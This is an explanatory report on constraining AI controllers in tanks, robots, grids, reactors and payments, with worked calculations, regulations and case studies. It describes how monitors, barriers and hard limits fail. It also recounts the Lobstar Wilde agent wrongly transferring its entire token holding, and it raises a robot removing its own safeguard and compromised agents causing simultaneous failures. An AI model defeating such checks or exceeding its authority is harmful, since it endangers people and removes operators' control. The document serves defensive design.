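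The monitor has to act well before the process reaches its limit. Suppose an AI controller fills a tank with a floor area of 10 m², and the water must not rise above 2.0 metres. With the outlet closed, the pump can add 0.5 m³ a minute, which raises the level by 5 centimetres. The backup controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes two minutes, so the water could rise another 10 centimetres. The monitor reads the level once a minute, so the water may rise 5 centimetres between readings, and the gauge may be wrong by 2 centimetres. The backup must therefore take over at 2.00 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 1.83 metres.

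The AI controller cannot use the top 17 centimetres of the tank. If this makes the backup take over often, staff may be tempted to raise the limit, but a faster valve would be a safer way to gain space. If the AI controller resumes control as soon as the water falls below 1.83 metres, the two controllers may keep switching back and forth, so a lower restart level would be better. After an unexplained takeover, a person should find the cause before the AI controller resumes.

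Runtime assurance works only if the backup can reach a safe state from every condition the monitor allows. Closing a valve can be enough for a tank, but a two-legged robot carrying a patient may have no simple backup, because even standing still requires constant balancing.

### A limit that tightens as the tank fills

Instead of switching controllers, engineers can restrict the AI controller's commands more and more as the process approaches a limit. A control barrier does this with a mathematical condition:

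**ḣ ≥ −αh**

Here *h* is the remaining margin, *ḣ* is its rate of change, and the constant *α* sets how quickly the controller may use up the margin.

In the same tank, the limit is 2.0 metres and the water is at 1.8 metres, so the margin *h* is 0.2 metres. If *α* is 0.1 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 metres a minute. Over a floor area of 10 m², this allows a net inflow of at most 0.2 m³ a minute. If 0.1 m³ a minute is leaving through the outlet, the pump may add at most 0.3 m³ a minute. When the AI controller requests 0.5 m³ a minute, a small program between it and the pump reduces the flow to 0.3 m³ a minute.

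The permitted net inflow falls to 0.1 m³ a minute at 1.9 metres and to zero at 2.0 metres. Even at the fastest permitted rate, the margin halves about every seven minutes, so the water approaches the limit without crossing it. If the water reaches 2.1 metres, *h* is negative and the condition requires a net outflow of at least 0.1 m³ a minute.

This guarantee depends on accurate measurements and a correct model of the tank. If the gauge sticks at 1.5 metres while the water is at 1.8 metres, the program calculates a margin of 0.5 metres and lets the pump run at full speed. The water passes the limit five minutes later, even with 0.1 m³ a minute leaving through the outlet.

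The model may also be wrong even when the gauge is right. If the outlet is blocked but the program still assumes that 0.1 m³ a minute is leaving, it will allow that much inflow even at 2.0 metres. The water will keep rising towards 2.1 metres, where the net outflow the program requires cancels the error.

If the program recalculates the limit only every 15 minutes, it could allow 0.2 m³ a minute for the whole period, which would raise the water by 30 centimetres, from 1.8 to 2.1 metres. With this value of *α*, any interval longer than ten minutes can let the water rise above its maximum level. The condition also assumes that the pump can slow down as soon as the program tells it to.

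Engineers can allow for small gauge errors by setting the program's limit at 1.9 metres instead of 2.0. The error from a stuck gauge can exceed any margin, so the tank still needs a separate float switch. If the barrier program reads the same gauge as the AI controller, analysts should not count it as an independent layer in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

### AI control at ENEOS Materials

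ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, has used AI to control part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi since 2022. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and uses distillation columns to separate it from other hydrocarbons. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators at one column had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed to do this.

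The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers from JSR and the automation company Yokogawa first trained a reinforcement learning model on a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) writes that they built the simulator from the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. The engineers then checked the model against past operating data, including periods with problems, and against live data. Experienced operators judged whether its instructions made sense. If the engineers could not explain the model's behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they trained it again.

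For the next six months the model only gave recommendations. Operators reviewed them and entered the settings they accepted into the control system by hand.

The model controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never had to take over, and all the product met its specification. People adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the model, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active. Operators could stop the model and return to conventional operation, and the companies had planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

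The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model kept working despite outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year and modifications made during the shutdown. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the model in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to it.

The companies also report about 40% less steam use than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. It also does not show how much a better conventional controller could have saved.

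These results come from companies with an interest in the project's success. Yokogawa sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's article. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports how often the rule-based limits or interlocks intervened, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model made no dangerous errors or made some that the other layers stopped.

The task was also narrow, with one column, two valves and clear measures of success. This made it possible to simulate the process and check the model's decisions against those of experienced operators. An agent that could change settings throughout a plant would be much harder to test this way. Sakura recommends using AI only where conventional control is still inadequate, which also limits how much of a plant depends on AI.

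### Machines that move and carry loads

Stopping can make both the reactor and the tank safe, but a moving machine may injure someone if it stops too suddenly or lets go of its load.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries an upright, evenly weighted box at 1.5 metres a second. The box is 1.6 metres tall and 0.4 metres deep. If a person steps into the robot's path, braking at 3 m/s² would stop it within about 0.4 metres, but the box would tip forward if braking exceeded about 2.5 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² keeps the box upright but takes about 1.1 metres. If the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react, it travels another 0.45 metres before braking, so it must detect the person at least 1.6 metres away. At half the speed and the same braking rate, that distance falls to about 0.5 metres. A speed limit near people can therefore be safer than harder braking, and a separate controller can enforce it regardless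 of the AI model's commands.

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop may trigger a protective movement instead of freezing the machine, and it must supplement other safeguards rather than replace them. The machine must also not drop or throw anything it holds, even if it loses power or its network connection. One solution is a gripper held closed by a spring and opened by a motor, which keeps hold of the load if the power fails.

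Autonomous mobile machines must work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A remote supervisor, if the design includes one, may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, so collision protection should not rely on an AI model reached over a network.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, such as limiting the force and pressure of any contact. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for research on robot safety, argue that existing standards focus too much on collisions. A robot that hands a knife to a toddler may never touch the child, so a limit on force would not prevent the injury. They also point out that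 an advanced robot might reach its own hardware and remove a safeguard. A physical guard is therefore independent of the AI model only if the robot cannot reach it.

Robots that have to balance fall if their power is cut. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots of this kind. General-purpose household robots are even harder to make safe. Alt and colleagues say that defining safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child is an open problem, because there are too many possible situations to list.

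### European rules for safety functions that use machine learning

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One example could be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a machine when someone comes too close. The European Parliament's summary lists these functions among six categories that a third party must assess, so the manufacturer cannot approve them alone.

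The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. It clearly covers a model that continues to learn in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it also covers a model trained in advance and then fixed, which would include most safety components based on machine learning. This interpretation is not official, and it would bring testing companies more work. An industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), cited the risk of differing interpretations as a reason for delay, but the starting date has not changed.

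A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. No machine may change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. For example, an optimiser could not raise its machine's trip setting to a dangerous level.

The European Union changed the rules again in July 2026. The AI Act would have required machinery with an AI safety component to meet its requirements for high-risk systems directly, in addition to those in the Machinery Regulation. The EU removed this overlap and told the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational risk organisation, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them.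 Whether the duties are kept will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, leaving the driver with no record that could explain the failure. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. But these records exist only so that national authorities can check compliance, and the Regulation does not give the driver a right to see them.

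The forklift is also a difficult case for Koelemij's rule that protection layers must be deterministic and separate from AI. A simple laser scanner can stop the truck for any object in its path, but the truck has to approach pallets to pick them up. A camera system can learn to distinguish a pallet from a person, though it will sometimes be wrong. If people step in front of the truck 20 times a day, 250 days a year, and the system misses 1 person in 1,000, it will miss about five people a year. The same failure rate would be excellent for a reactor trip that is needed only once every ten years.

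The truck can use both the scanner and the camera system. The scanner slows the truck to walking pace whenever anything is close, and the camera system can add an emergency stop but cannot cancel the speed limit. If the camera system misses someone, the lower speed gives the driver more time to brake.

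## Power, water and other networks: preventing local errors from spreading

Protection layers around a reactor or a robot keep an error from growing within one site. But a networked site in perfect order can still fail because of an event 100 kilometres away. In a cascading failure, one component fails and its load shifts to others, which then fail as well.

### How one lost line takes the others with it

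Suppose a city uses 240 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Three power lines bring in cheap hydroelectric power, and a gas plant in the city can generate up to 150 MW at a higher price. Line A can carry 150 MW, and lines B and C can carry 100 MW each. Power divides among the lines according to their impedance (their opposition to alternating current), so nobody chooses how much each line carries. Line A has half the impedance of B or C, so it carries twice as much power as either.

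An AI agent schedules the imports. Engineers have told it to minimise costs without overloading a line, so it imports all 240 MW.

| Imports | Situation | Line A (limit 150 MW) | Line B (limit 100 MW) | Line C (limit 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | All lines working | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 240 MW | A fails | 0 | **120** | **120** |
| 240 MW | B fails | **160** | 0 | 80 |
| 200 MW | A fails | 0 | 100 | 100 |
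| 200 MW | B fails | 133 | 0 | 67 |

While all three lines work, each is well within its limit and the agent has followed its instructions. Then a storm disables A, and B and C have to carry 120 MW each. Overloaded lines heat up and sag until they touch a tree or automatic protection disconnects them. If B disconnects first, C has to carry all 240 MW and soon disconnects too. The gas plant cannot supply the whole city, so it shuts down and the city loses power. The 2003 blackout, the largest in US history, was also a cascade. PNNL, a US government laboratory, says it led a project afterwards to put more precise measuring devices on the grid (PNNL, 2026).

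Grid operators guard against cascades with the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Here the rule limits imports to 200 MW, although the three lines can carry 350 MW in total, and the gas plant has to supply the other 40 MW. The grid is in a hazardous state when one more failure would overload a line. No meter measures this, so a program has to check for it by removing each component in turn from a model of the grid and recalculating the flows.

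The safe limit also changes when a line fails. Once A has failed, losing B as well would put all the imports on C, so operators have to cut imports from 200 to 100 MW before anything else fails. A fixed cap of 200 MW in the agent's permissions would therefore be too high on the day of the storm, although it would be safe on most days. The program that enforces the limit has to recalculate it after every failure, and it needs accurate data on which lines are in service.

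If gas power costs $10 more per megawatt-hour than imported power, following the rule by generating 40 MW in the city all year costs an extra $3.5 million. Lines usually take some minutes to overheat, so the company might instead import 240 MW and rely on the agent to cut imports quickly when A fails. Suppose A fails twice a year and the agent fails to react 1 time in 100. The city then has a blackout every 50 years on average. If each blackout lasts six hours and costs customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the average cost is 0.02 × 240 × 6 × $10,000 = $288,000 a year. On these figures, the plan would still look profitable if the agent failed 1 time in 10 and the city had a blackout every five years.

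The calculation leaves out the fact that the company keeps the savings while customers who never agreed to the risk lose power. Nobody knows how often the agent would fail in a storm, when its data links may fail along with the lines. If the company wants the extra capacity, a simple automatic switch that cuts imports whenever A disconnects would do the same job and be much easier to test.

### Timing and dependence between services

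Electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second, so many small actions at the same moment can be as dangerous as one large one. Suppose 20,000 households let AI agents charge their cars when power is cheap. If the price drops at midnight and all the agents switch on 7-kilowatt chargers, demand jumps by 140 MW. Limiting each agent's authority would not help, because each already controls only one charger. If each charger adds a random delay of up to half an hour, demand rises by less than 5 MW a minute.

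Water networks have their own timing problem. When a valve suddenly stops water that is flowing at 1 metre a second, the pressure rises by roughly the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in flow speed:

**1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar**

Closing a water valve quickly sends a pressure wave along the pipe that can burst a weak joint kilometres away. In a 3-kilometre pipe, the surge reaches its full size if the valve closes in less than six seconds, the time the wave takes to reach the far end and return. Closing the same valve over several minutes is usually harmless. Engineers can fit the valve with a motor geared so slow that no command can close it quickly.

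Services also depend on each other. Pumps and phone masts need electricity, and the crews who repair power lines need phones. Suppose a grid agent has to disconnect 20 MW for eight hours and picks a circuit with few homes on it. The circuit also supplies the water works described earlier, whose reservoir lasts six hours by day. Nothing seems wrong until the reservoir empties and the town runs out of water. The agent had data on how much power the circuit used but not on what the power was for. A list of protected circuits, enforced at the switches, would prevent this as long as someone keeps it up to date.

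### From field devices to business systems

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels. The first three columns below follow the operational technology guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which lists established and potential uses of AI. The last column adds what an error could do.

| Level | What is there | Uses of AI | What an error can do |
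|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models | Mislead every level above |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that each run one process | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, holding a safe state | Move equipment in one place, often within a second |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control software for one process or line | Detecting early signs of faults and alerting operators | Hide a fault or raise a false alarm |
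| 3: site-wide supervision | Records of past readings, production scheduling | Predicting maintenance, recommending settings | Postpone the same repair on many machines |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems, often for many sites | Planning work, looking for cyberattacks in plant and office data | Mislead managers, or affect every site if a route to the equipment exists |

Errors take effect fastest at the lowest level of control, where a faulty model in one local controller may damage a pump before anyone notices, but the damage is limited to that pump. A business system, at the top level, normally has no authority over equipment. If someone connects it to the controllers to save staff a step, one bad output can reach every pumping station the company owns.

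Maintenance tools at level 3 can cause harm even though they only make predictions. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a hypothetical tool meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk they list for it is replacing equipment too early. On a power grid, missing a failure is worse, because the grid loses a generator without warning. If the same model misses the same fault in several generators, they may fail around the same time, which the N−1 rule does not cover.

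False alarms are also a problem, because staff may soon stop acting on alarms if most are false. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 2 of a company's 200 generators will fail in the next month, and a prediction tool flags 90% of those but also 5% of the healthy ones. It will raise about 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

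### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It first asks companies to check whether an established technology would meet the need, since AI usually makes a system more complex. Five pieces of advice bear most directly on what an AI system can change:

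- **Send data one way.** The plant pushes data out to the AI system, which gets no lasting access back into the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no standing route to the equipment.
- **Test away from the live system.** Companies start with simple simulations, move on to realistic test systems that include real hardware, and only then try the AI in production.
- **Limit active control without a person.** The agencies give two reasons, safety and delay. Where AI does update control logic, they want points at which a person can step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from a different sensor.
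- **Set thresholds for returning to conventional control.** If the AI's performance falls below a set level, conventional automation or manual operation takes over.
- **Keep language models out of safety decisions.**

Under the advice on data flow, an AI system receives data and sends nothing back, so it can only advise. A company that wants AI to control something has to open a second path for commands, which it can restrict as much as it likes.

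Limiting active control is a looser requirement, because the guidance still allows some active control and sets no numerical limit. A person cannot approve actions that have to happen within a second, so either conventional automation or an AI system operating within fixed limits has to handle them.

The threshold for switching from an AI system to a fallback needs to use a measurement that does not come from the AI. A water company might compare an AI forecast of demand with flow meter readings every hour and return to its old forecasting method after three consecutive errors of more than 10%. The old method has to keep running in the background, and staff must still know how to use it.

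In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC expect that, as companies gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values towards detecting anomalies. Anomaly detection can catch faults that a fixed limit misses, but it depends on what the software has learned to treat as normal. If an attacker or a slowly drifting model raises the pressure a little each week, the software may learn to treat the higher pressure as normal. Companies should therefore keep the fixed limits when they add anomaly detection.

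### Grid tools that give advice

Most of the AI tools for power grids that laboratories and operators described in 2026 give advice. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a group of AI agents that run grid studies and explain their recommendations to operators. The laboratory says GridMind consistently produced correct results with different AI models and does not replace operators. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing real-time AI analysis to help operators respond to attacks and other disturbances. According to PNNL (2026), that work starts in a simulated control room, which fits the advice to test away from the live system.

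Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a pilot at California's grid operator, where they work. A language model helps staff manage planned maintenance outages, when a line or power station is out of service for repairs. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the software company OATI consulted more than 200 of the operator's staff and trained its models on past outages and operating procedures. A developer told the outlet that "we're not really doing predictions here". OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a vendor's account of a 2026 conference panel, describes three industry projects as moving from pilot to production.

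Maintenance scheduling affects the risk of cascades because a line under repair carries no power, just like a line that a storm has knocked down. If line A in the earlier example is out for maintenance, the city can safely import only 100 MW. A tool that overlooks one outage request could lead staff to approve work on two lines at once. Staff should therefore run the conventional N−1 calculation on every schedule, whether a person or a tool drafted it.

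AI may also speed up that calculation. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* presents GENCO, a neural network that solves grid equations, and reports that it was successfully validated on the layout of a real transmission grid. GENCO is part of a $14 million project whose partners include Con Edison and New York's grid operator, according to the laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*.

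Speed matters because the number of cases grows quickly when failures are combined. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures but about 50 million possible pairs. Conventional software could not examine every pair in detail each time conditions change. A fast neural network could screen the pairs and pass those it flags as risky to a conventional solver. Pairs that it wrongly marks as safe are dangerous because nobody looks at them again. The conventional solver should still check every failure of a single component and a random sample of the pairs that the network has marked as safe.

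### The reactor test at Purdue University

In July 2026, researchers announced that they had adjusted the power of a nuclear reactor at Purdue University remotely and automatically. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) and Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) both describe two stages. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, and used AI only in the second stage, when they added a reinforcement learning model.

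The reactor, PUR-1, produces about as much power as 10 microwaves use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). The test linked it to computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. The system calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and smoothed out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout.

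*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) explains the design behind this. A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine, kept up to date with live data. PUR-1's controller, which handles more than 2,000 parameters, sends data to the twin through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. The twin can send commands only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig's motor moves a rod made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, which changes the reactor's power slightly. This was apparently the rod used in the July test. The rig has its own controller and is not connected to the reactor's control system.

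This is one way to give an AI system some control while keeping the plant's outgoing data flow one-way. The command path leads only to the test rod, which has a small effect on the reactor. When operators measured that effect, they were able to offset each of the rod's movements. A faulty or compromised model could move the test rod as far as it goes, but it could not operate the main control rods or the safety system.

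The twin has to keep up with the reactor's one-second cycle. Sending the encrypted data took 390 milliseconds on average, which leaves 610 milliseconds for calculating and displaying the results. If a command takes another 390 milliseconds to return, only 220 remain for the calculation. When data go missing, software estimates the reactor's state until the readings resume. This keeps the loop running, but the controller is then acting on a prediction that gets less reliable the longer the gap lasts.

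The twin is accurate enough for advice. Over a full operating cycle, its power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. A faster model of the neutrons in the core differed from a detailed simulation by 3.6% on average, but that average hid errors of up to 70% in some places, such as near the control rods, where a controller would act.

Idaho National Laboratory has not said how steady the reactor's power was, how long the reinforcement learning model ran or whether it did better than the ordinary control loop. The announcement is therefore much better evidence for the design than for the model. A power station's reactor produces hundreds of thousands of times as much heat as this one, and a rod with a small effect could not run it. Giving AI control over the main rods would also remove the separation that made this test safe.

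### An agent that decides whether to reboot a live process

PUR-1's design keeps the AI away from the main controls. By contrast, *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm that has authority to interrupt a plant's main controls, though so far only on an emulated network, a software copy of a plant. Le and Stadler trained the agent to defend two water tanks, their two controllers and three supervisory computers against intruders.

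Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of the data packets moving between parts of the network. It uses these to estimate how far an intruder has got, then picks one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its passwords and network address, which can briefly interrupt the plant.

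The agent learned by trying to keep a total cost low. Le and Stadler set the costs for each 30-second period:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| An intruder has probed a computer | 0.2 |
| An intruder has gained access to a computer | 1.5 |
| An intruder has learned from a computer how to control the tanks | 3.5 |
| An intruder has tampered with a tank process | 10 |
| The agent resets one computer | 2 |
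| The agent resets one tank process | 3 |
| The agent resets everything | 12 |

These numbers affect how readily an agent interrupts the plant. Le and Stadler compared their agents with a simple rule that resets a component when the expected cost of leaving it alone passes a threshold based on the cost of a reset. With a threshold of 3, the rule resets a tank process once the chance of tampering exceeds 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. Resetting a process that has a 70% chance of being healthy may be acceptable for a water tank. The reset cost would have to be set far higher than 3 for a pump that cools a reactor.

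The training data covered 40,000 periods, or 14 days of traffic. A full model of how the traffic depends on the state of the network would have needed about 100 million periods, which would take 95 years to collect at that rate. Le and Stadler therefore modelled only how the traffic depends on the attacker's current action. The best agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them as it runs. In 20 test runs of 50 minutes against each of three simulated attackers, it performed nearly as well as an ideal defender that can see everything.

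Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves. Real intruders will not follow that model, and Le and Stadler did not test how well the agent copes with other networks or kinds of attack. They also write that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they test the agent on industrial equipment.

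None of the agent's six inputs is a water level, so the agent can reset a tank's controls without knowing whether the tank is nearly full. If the pump keeps running while its controller restarts, the tank may overflow. A check outside the agent could block a reset unless the water level is in a safe range and the pump has stopped.

Asking a person to approve every reset would often be too slow, because in the model an intruder can reach a tank in five 30-second steps. The agent's authority could instead depend on the equipment. It could reset supervisory computers by itself, since well-designed tank controllers keep working without them. Resetting a tank process would require the level check, and resetting everything would require a person's approval. The agent should also have a limit on how many resets it can order. Without one, it could order 120 an hour, and an intruder who made harmless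 traffic look suspicious could use the resets to shut down the plant.

### Limits that hold when the agent is compromised

The N−1 rule assumes that large components usually fail one at a time. An attacker who controls an agent can break this assumption by causing many failures at once and choosing the worst moment for them. A faulty update installed at every site on the same night could also cause many failures at once.

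Suppose a grid keeps 500 MW in reserve so that it can survive the loss of its largest power station. One company's agent runs batteries at ten sites, each of which can supply or absorb up to 40 MW. Switching one site from full supply to full charging takes 80 MW from the grid, which the reserve can cover. But if the agent switches all ten at once, the grid loses 800 MW, more than the reserve can cover. As with the payment caps, a limit has to cover all ten sites together, along with those of any other company that uses the same agent.

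Capping the combined change at 500 MW would match the reserve only while the power station is running, and an attacker could wait until it fails. Limiting the rate of change is more robust. If the electronics at each site allow a change of only 4 MW a minute, the full 800 MW change takes 20 minutes, which gives operators time to start other plants or disconnect the batteries. The agent must not be able to reprogram this limit.

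The drawback is that batteries are valuable partly because they react within a second when a power station fails. A device at each site can preserve this fast response by measuring the grid's frequency, which falls when there is too little power. The device would allow a fast increase in supply when the frequency is low and limit every other change to 4 MW a minute. The agent could then earn money by charging when power is cheap, but a compromised agent could not drop 800 MW at once.

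## Money and markets: transaction limits and trading controls

A mistaken payment is easiest to correct before settlement finality, the point after which neither the payer nor the payer's bank can cancel the transfer. Some payment methods reach that point within seconds.

### From instruction to settlement

An agent could pay a fraudster $2,000 by card, by instant bank transfer or on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain with no bank in charge.

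| | Card | Instant bank transfer | Blockchain transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The bank that issued the card approves or declines it | The payer's bank checks the balance and its own limits | The network checks only the signature and the balance |
| Who can hold it | The merchant can reserve the amount and collect it later | The payer's bank can pause a suspicious payment | Nobody, unless the wallet has its own delay |
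| Who can cancel it | The merchant, before collecting the money | Usually nobody, once the bank has sent it | Nobody, once the network has confirmed it |
| How the money can come back | The cardholder disputes the payment | The bank asks the recipient's bank to return it | The recipient chooses to send it back |
| When it becomes final | Often a day or more later | Within seconds | Within seconds or up to about an hour, depending on the network |

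A successful card dispute leads to a chargeback, in which the issuing bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The original payment still counts as settled, and the chargeback is a new payment in the opposite direction. Chargebacks cover fraud and undelivered goods, but a cardholder who merely regrets what an agent bought has a much weaker case.

Finality is also useful, because a supplier can ship goods safely only when nobody can take the payment back. A company can match the payment method to the risk. It might let its agent pay new suppliers only by card, send bank transfers only to suppliers whose details a clerk has checked, and make blockchain transfers only from a wallet that holds little money.

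An order to buy shares goes through more stages:

1. **Broker.** The agent sends the order to a broker, whose software can hold or reject it.
2. **Exchange.** The exchange matches the order with a seller. The agent can cancel any part that has not traded, but an order to buy at the best available price often trades within a fraction of a second.
3. **Trade.** Both sides are now committed. The exchange can cancel trades at plainly wrong prices, but otherwise the agent can only trade the other way.
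4. **Settlement.** In the US, the shares and the cash normally change hands one business day later.

A trader has no right to cancel a trade during the day between execution and settlement. Suppose the agent buys 10,000 shares at $20 when it should have bought 1,000. It can sell the extra 9,000 at once, but the mistake costs $900 if the price has slipped to $19.90, and $9,000 if the agent's own selling pushes the average price down to $19. The most useful checks therefore take place at the broker, before the order reaches the exchange.

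### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, Nik Pash, a developer who worked at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an account on the social network X and a crypto wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave the wallet about 5% of all the tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who asked it for money.

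One user asked the agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320 in total, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent the user every Lobstar token in the wallet, 52,439,283 according to ChainCatcher.

Reports of the tokens' value differ. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts it at about $441,000. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives $250,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a quoted price, and the price was changing fast. The two higher figures imply about 0.85 cents a token, and the lowest implies about 0.48 cents. SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000.

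The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only $40,000. The higher values were based on a quoted price, which holds only for small sales. Many crypto tokens trade through a pool, a program that holds tokens and money and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 5 million tokens and $42,000, which makes each token worth 0.84 cents. Fifty million tokens are then worth $420,000 on paper. If someone sells them all to the pool, it will hold 55 million tokens and $42,000 × 5 ÷ 55, or about $3,800, so the seller receives about $38,200. For the same reason, Pash could not have sold the tokens for $450,000 that day.

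ChainCatcher and Sikder report that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens, a thousandth of what it sent. One X user suggested another explanation, that the agent had misread the token's decimal places.

In the post-mortem *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, blames the loss on the AI agent's lost memory. The agent's session had crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded 200 characters. The agent normally saved important facts to a file when its memory filled up, but a crash did not trigger this step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it learned that it often gave tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

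The memory explanation fits better. In all the accounts, the agent emptied its holding of the token, and a decimal error would have matched that exact amount only by coincidence. The figure of 52,439 may be the amount sent divided by a thousand. At the reported prices, $320 would have bought between 38,000 and 67,000 tokens, so the figure is plausible but proves little.

Pash is not an impartial source. SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention generated trading fees that raised the wallet's balance above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The blockchain record confirms the transfer but does not show why it happened.

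The right limit would have worked whichever explanation is true.

| Limit | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| $500 a transfer | Blocks it at every reported value |
| 100,000 tokens a transfer | Blocks it without needing a price |
| 1% of the holding a transfer | Blocks it, but would allow a gift of about $4,400 at the higher price |
| A separate wallet for gifts, holding $1,000 | Limits the loss to $1,000 |
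| Two transfers an hour | No effect, because there was only one |
| A cap on SOL alone | No effect, because the agent sent a different token |

The last row is easy to overlook. Pash put in $50,000 and might reasonably have assumed that the agent could lose no more than that, but strangers then added an asset worth several times as much to its wallet. A wallet needs a default limit of zero for any asset that its owner has not considered.

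The limit must also be enforced where the agent cannot bypass it. Anyone who holds a wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises transfers, can send everything in the wallet. So either a separate program must hold the key and check each request, or the wallet's code on the blockchain must enforce the limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through conventional software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

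Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server.

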